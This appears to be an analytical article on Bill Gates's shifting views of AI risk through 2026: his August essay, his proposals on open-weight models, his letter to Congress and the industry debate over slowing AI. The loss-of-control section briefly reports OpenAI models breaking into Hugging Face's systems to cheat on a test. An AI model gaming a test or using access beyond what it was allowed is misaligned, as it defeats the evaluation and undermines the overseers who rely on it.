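Gates's view of how AI would affect jobs changed steadily. In 2023 he expected it mainly to help people work more efficiently for the next few years. By September 2024 he saw "no limit" to its effect on jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates compares regulating AI to moderating free speech and ‘crazy stuff’* (2024). TweakTown's *Bill Gates weighs in on the AI Revolution* quotes his 2025 prediction that "intelligence will be completely free", for which he gave medical diagnosis and drug design as examples. That August he admitted that the pace surprised even him and said that experts could not tell whether AI would replace humans in one year or ten, according to Coacci's *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’* (2025).

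That uncertainty matters for the question of slowing down because Gates had said on the 2024 podcast that higher productivity should be a phenomenal opportunity if political capacity kept up with the speed of change. A government can rewrite its tax system and retrain people in ten years, but it can do very little in one. His condition for a good outcome therefore depended on the pace of AI, which he thought nobody could control.

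In his annual letter of January 2026, Gates wrote that "of all the things humans have ever created ..." (Fortune, 2026). He also ranked the risk of somebody using open-source AI tools to make a biological weapon above the risk of a natural pandemic. He had given bioterrorism part of one sentence in his 2023 essay.

Gates's usual answer to bad actors, that the good guys should have better AI, works poorly against a virus made with AI's help. He had illustrated it with cyber defence, where a company can fix a flaw and send the patch to millions of machines within days. Vaccines take much longer; even the record-breaking COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test, and then factories had to make billions of doses. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, either. One somewhat reassuring point from the Hacker News discussion is that having step-by-step instructions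 for a virus is very different from being able to follow them in a laboratory. Better AI could narrow that gap by helping with the laboratory work, and holding back the most capable models would then protect people in a way that a stronger defensive AI could not.

By January 2026, biological weapons and job losses had gained the most prominence in Gates's account of AI risk, while misinformation had become less prominent. He had added loss of control to his list of main risks but did not treat it as urgent. According to GeekWire, he later told reporters that he had expected loss of control to be a distant problem.

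## Gates's warnings from August to December 2026

On 26 August 2026, Gates wrote in a nearly 6,000-word essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". He also gave a round of interviews about the essay. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course.

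### The August essay

Gates put jobs first among his warnings. He thought earlier technologies were a poor guide, because Americans had moved from farms to offices over several generations and the new jobs had needed human thought. He argued that AI could do the thinking and that companies could adopt it quickly. Personal computers, he said on Good Morning America, took 20 years to change working life significantly. He conceded that AI might not push American unemployment to its 1933 level of 25%, but he expected that many of the lost jobs would never come back.

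Gates forecast more than his evidence supported. *Guest essay*, an abridged version of the text, cites a significant fall in employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but none among their older colleagues. A month later, he told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, according to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026).

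The second risk was that AI would help people do more harm. Criminals with little skill could attack companies and governments, and attackers were gaining new abilities faster than defenders could fix the weaknesses. Governments would get autonomous weapons and cheaper surveillance. Under the same risk, Gates warned that AI systems themselves "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control", a line that Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development* quotes from CNN. The third risk was to children and relationships. An AI companion is always available and never gets angry. Gates had few friends as a boy and worked hard to learn social skills, and he doubted that he would have made the effort if he had had one.

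Gates's first remedy was to create new institutions. Each country would have bodies that could set priorities across ministries, and an international organisation would borrow from nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body* quotes him as saying that countries "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders" whatever they do at home. The ozone treaties are the most like a slowdown of his models, because governments agreed to cut production of profitable chemicals on a timetable and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But those cuts were much easier because manufacturers could switch to substitutes.

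In longer extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio ran as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), Gates says he expects AI to require a far larger effort than the reorganisation of the American government after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

His other two remedies would slow the use of AI at work without slowing its development. One was to keep some jobs for people, such as telling a patient about an incurable disease, even where machines could do them. The other was a tax on AI use and robots, since an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately.

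He expected the tax to slow the change only "a little", and his example of a $10-an-hour robot replacing a $20-an-hour worker suggests why. American employers pay payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so the worker costs about $21.50 an hour. The tax would have to add about $11.50 an hour to the robot's cost, more than doubling it, to make the two cost the same. An AI expert questioned his prescriptions in Good Morning America's story, and Gates left open who would choose the reserved jobs and how to stop companies from using robots in them.

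### Why he spoke

Gates told GeekWire that people in AI had for years named points at which the industry would stop and think hard: easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, machines that people depend on emotionally, mass job losses and loss of control. He said the essay came from realising that the industry was passing these points: "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds."

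He was more specific with Klein, saying AI had crossed the cyber and biological thresholds "early this year". Models had found security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years. He said small groups with the latest tools could now design a new pathogen, which only states could do before. These are much stronger examples than jobs, where by his own account the damage had barely begun.

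Gates was less consistent about loss of control. In the August interview quoted in The Next Web's *How Bill Gates uses AI*, he said that he had once thought the problem was many years away but that "we're seeing lack of control" already. He told GeekWire about a podcast with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who had said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable. Fortune (2026) added an example that Gates had not used, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models, to cheat on a test.

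In October, Digital Journal's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026) reported that Gates said the risk of AI "getting out of control" was still years away, and that the immediate worry was "bad people" using existing systems without safeguards. Perhaps in August he meant systems that sometimes disobey their makers, as the Hugging Face intruders did, and in October he meant a system that nobody could stop. Even so, his view had changed considerably since March 2023, when he denied that recent advances had made the problem more urgent.

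In 2023, Gates named two demonstrations that had struck him as revolutionary. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that technology had stunned him a third time, in 2026. He saw the irony in "innovation lover is scared and says we're not ready".

### "I would likely support it"

"If someone had a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally," Gates wrote in the essay, he "would likely support it". He did not think this would happen. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* quotes his reason, which was that geopolitical and economic incentives "are pushing too hard to go full speed ahead".

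In April 2023 Gates had asked Reuters who could stop, whether every country would agree and why anyone should. The words "credible" and "globally" reflect the first two questions. He no longer asked the third because he now had an answer, writing that "we need time to prepare" for the social, political and economic upheaval.

The Future of Life Institute had wanted time to make AI systems safe, while Gates wrote mostly about people such as an accounting worker who loses a job to a bot. This difference affects which plan would satisfy him. Rules on how fast employers could replace staff would give workers time while labs kept training models, but would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. But Gates wrote "AI advances", which suggests that he meant the technology as well as its use.

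"Slowing down" is also milder than a pause. It could mean a cap on the growth of training compute, or a compulsory wait between models. Gates did not say which he meant, and his commitment was easy to make because it applied only to a plan he thought would never arrive. Still, he now said he would "likely" support a real plan, whereas in December 2024 he had said only that he "might" press a magic button to slow everything down.

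In 2023 Gates found it hard to understand how a global pause could work at all, but in August 2026 he instead predicted that governments and companies would not want one enough. He told GeekWire that people in the industry had said to him, "if everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too". That attitude makes a joint slowdown possible if somebody can organise it. Gates wanted governments to break the deadlock, but his example was compulsory monitoring of any model able to design new molecules, not a limit on the pace of AI development.

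Gates presented his international body as a way to manage the transition. In the same essay, he treated a complete stop as something to prevent, warning that if nobody found solutions, some groups would push for "stopping AI development and deployment altogether".

Gates expected the framework to take years to build and the trouble to arrive first. For the framework to be ready in time, either the institutions would have to be built faster than he thought likely, or AI would have to develop more slowly. He argued for building the institutions faster and left it to "someone" to slow AI.

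### From essay to legislation

Gates spent the autumn arguing for laws. In June, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to let the government test their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out making this a licensing requirement. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," Gates told GeekWire. He wanted to know which threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it. He had asked similar practical questions about the pause letter, but this time he was complaining that the policy was too weak.

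On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. A week later, CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* quoted Gates as saying that most of society was "still not aware of how quickly it's moving". By the end of the month, he had warned that AI could cause a "billion deaths". He had also called for Congress to legislate, as KSL's *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* reported. In October, he rejected Trump's view that companies could regulate themselves well enough to keep the world safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026).

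Olson (2026), in *Scoop*, described plans for a much larger campaign. Gates had consulted AI executives, researchers and safety advocates, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and was considering putting a lot of his own resources into the campaign. "I can reach CEOs on this better than you can," he told one person he consulted.

On 4 December, Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI*, which asked the incoming Congress to make AI its highest priority and called the analogy with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading". He had used the PC comparison himself in July 2023, when he expected AI to affect jobs about as much as PCs had. He also hardened a line from August, when he had described his feelings about the speed of AI as "more complicated" than his usual impatience for progress. He now called them "different".

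*Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the seven steps for the first 100 days in Gates's letter to Congress, in the order he gives them. The first two would speed AI up in one area, by having lawmakers use it and by funding trials in public services. The rest cover a central office for AI policy, jobs, powerful models, children's AI companions, and defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) quotes his warning to lawmakers that if they wait until the effect on jobs is much larger, "it will be too late".

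### What he would do about open models

Gates's most detailed proposal concerns open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone with a copy can remove. He set it out in pieces, to GeekWire, to Klein and in the letter as Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, summarised it. Together they come to this:

1. A company tests its most advanced models and shares the safety results with the government before release.
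2. If a model is below a set level of capability, the company can publish the weights as it does now. Judging by the thresholds Gates talks about, the level would depend on what the model can do in biology and hacking.
3. Above that level, nobody may release the model in a form that lets users strip out its safeguards. People could still use and customise it free of charge, but on hosting platforms where governments can check that the monitoring is working.
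4. A federal regulator enforces the limits, and companies report serious incidents.
5. The United States works with other countries, including China, on cyber and biological risks, with progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027.

The last step is essential because the best open-weight models are Chinese. An American ban alone would leave criminals free to download a Chinese model, which is the "good guys" problem that Gates raised in May 2023. The proposal also comes late. If closed models crossed both thresholds early in 2026, and open models trail them by about three months, as Sebastian Raschka estimated, then models with those abilities are probably already on private computers. New rules could still keep later, more dangerous models off those computers.

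It is still unclear where to draw the line. In 2024 Gates complained that defenders of open models became vague when he asked them about it, and the phrase "sufficiently powerful" in Fried's summary is also vague.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued the opposite earlier in August. Gizmodo called his essay "bizarre" and summarised it as saying that the best protection against AI's risks is to make the technology available to as many people as possible. His argument has more merit than Gizmodo allowed. Gates warned that AI would concentrate power where it already exists and make it cheaper for governments to monitor public opinion, but his scheme would have governments oversee the platforms on which everyone used the strongest models. He also told Klein that Anthropic had set its filters too high, so that people asking about cancer ended up with a weaker model. A researcher with an open model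 would not have that problem.

Gates has the better argument on biology, though, because vaccines take far longer to reach people than software patches do. It might therefore be sensible to set stricter limits on models that can design pathogens than on models that are only good at code.

### No off switch

On 3 December, the day before the letter, Gates told an Axios summit in San Francisco that he would be "stunned" if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyber event in the news. Bragg (2026) reported in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* that Gates expected the world to depend on AI to protect its banks and power grids. He said the idea of an "off switch" for such systems was a misconception, because shutting them down could cut power to hospitals or disable the country's cyber defences.

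This is a good reason not to rely on an emergency shutdown, but a weak one for rejecting a slowdown in development, since the pause letter would have left every existing system running. If anything, it is a reason to act early, because a shutdown becomes more disruptive with each hospital and grid that comes to rely on AI. The problem with a slowdown is that defenders want newer models to keep up with attackers. A joint halt would hold back both sides, but a unilateral one might leave the defenders with the older tools.

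### The industry's own plans

On 28 July, four weeks before Gates's essay, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. This effort would lay the groundwork for the credible plan that Gates did not expect.

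In August, Gates told GeekWire that everyone he knew who ran an AI company was worried, "everybody but Elon". Elon Musk had signed the pause letter that Gates rejected. Gates's forecast had begun to look less likely to hold by September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the call.

Amodei gave the details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposed a general pause but wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

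According to Fried, Gates said in his letter to Congress that he agreed with recent essays by Amodei and by Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. If he meant Amodei's November essay, as seems likely, he had gone further than in August and was now prepared to hold the "good guys" back a little without waiting for everybody else. An American law of this kind would slow American labs whether or not China did the same. A wait of 60 to 90 days is most or all of a three-month lead, though the labs would not lose all of that time because they could keep working with their older models.

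Unlike Gates, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on developing and deploying advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. She made the demand two days before the letter.

### The objections

In September, Klein presented Gates with the main objection, which is that product liability and companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe. Klein attributed this view to Trump, to the president's adviser David Sacks and, to a degree, to Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gates replied that AI needed a regulator, noting that drugs, aircraft and cars all face safety rules as well as lawsuits. "Say you kill 100 million people," he added, according to Olson. "You want to use a lawsuit?" In 2023 he had instead used cars to argue that people could manage AI.

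The arithmetic supports his argument. At about $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the damages would come to $1,000 trillion, about eight times the world's annual output. Lawsuits work better for fraud and faulty products than for harms on this scale. No company can pay more than it owns, so liability gives it little reason to guard against harms far beyond its own value.

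Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The same accusation could apply to Gates's proposal on open models, which would burden competitors of OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a large stake. The accusation would be stronger if Gates had left the rules to the labs, but he wrote that companies should not "lead the charge" and wanted elected officials to decide. Gizmodo credited him with writing an essay that did not read like a sales pitch.

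People who had spoken to Gates described the campaign to Olson as a "comeback tour" to repair a reputation damaged by his past association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gates has not been accused of wrongdoing in that case, and he called the association "a huge mistake". It may make people less willing to listen to him, but it has no bearing on whether his arguments about AI are right.

Bragg and Olson both contrasted Gates's new alarm with his July 2023 essay, which called the risks "real but manageable". His rejection of the pause letter three months before the essay is a more awkward comparison, because he was now asking governments to deal with a problem that FLI had wanted them to start working on in 2023.
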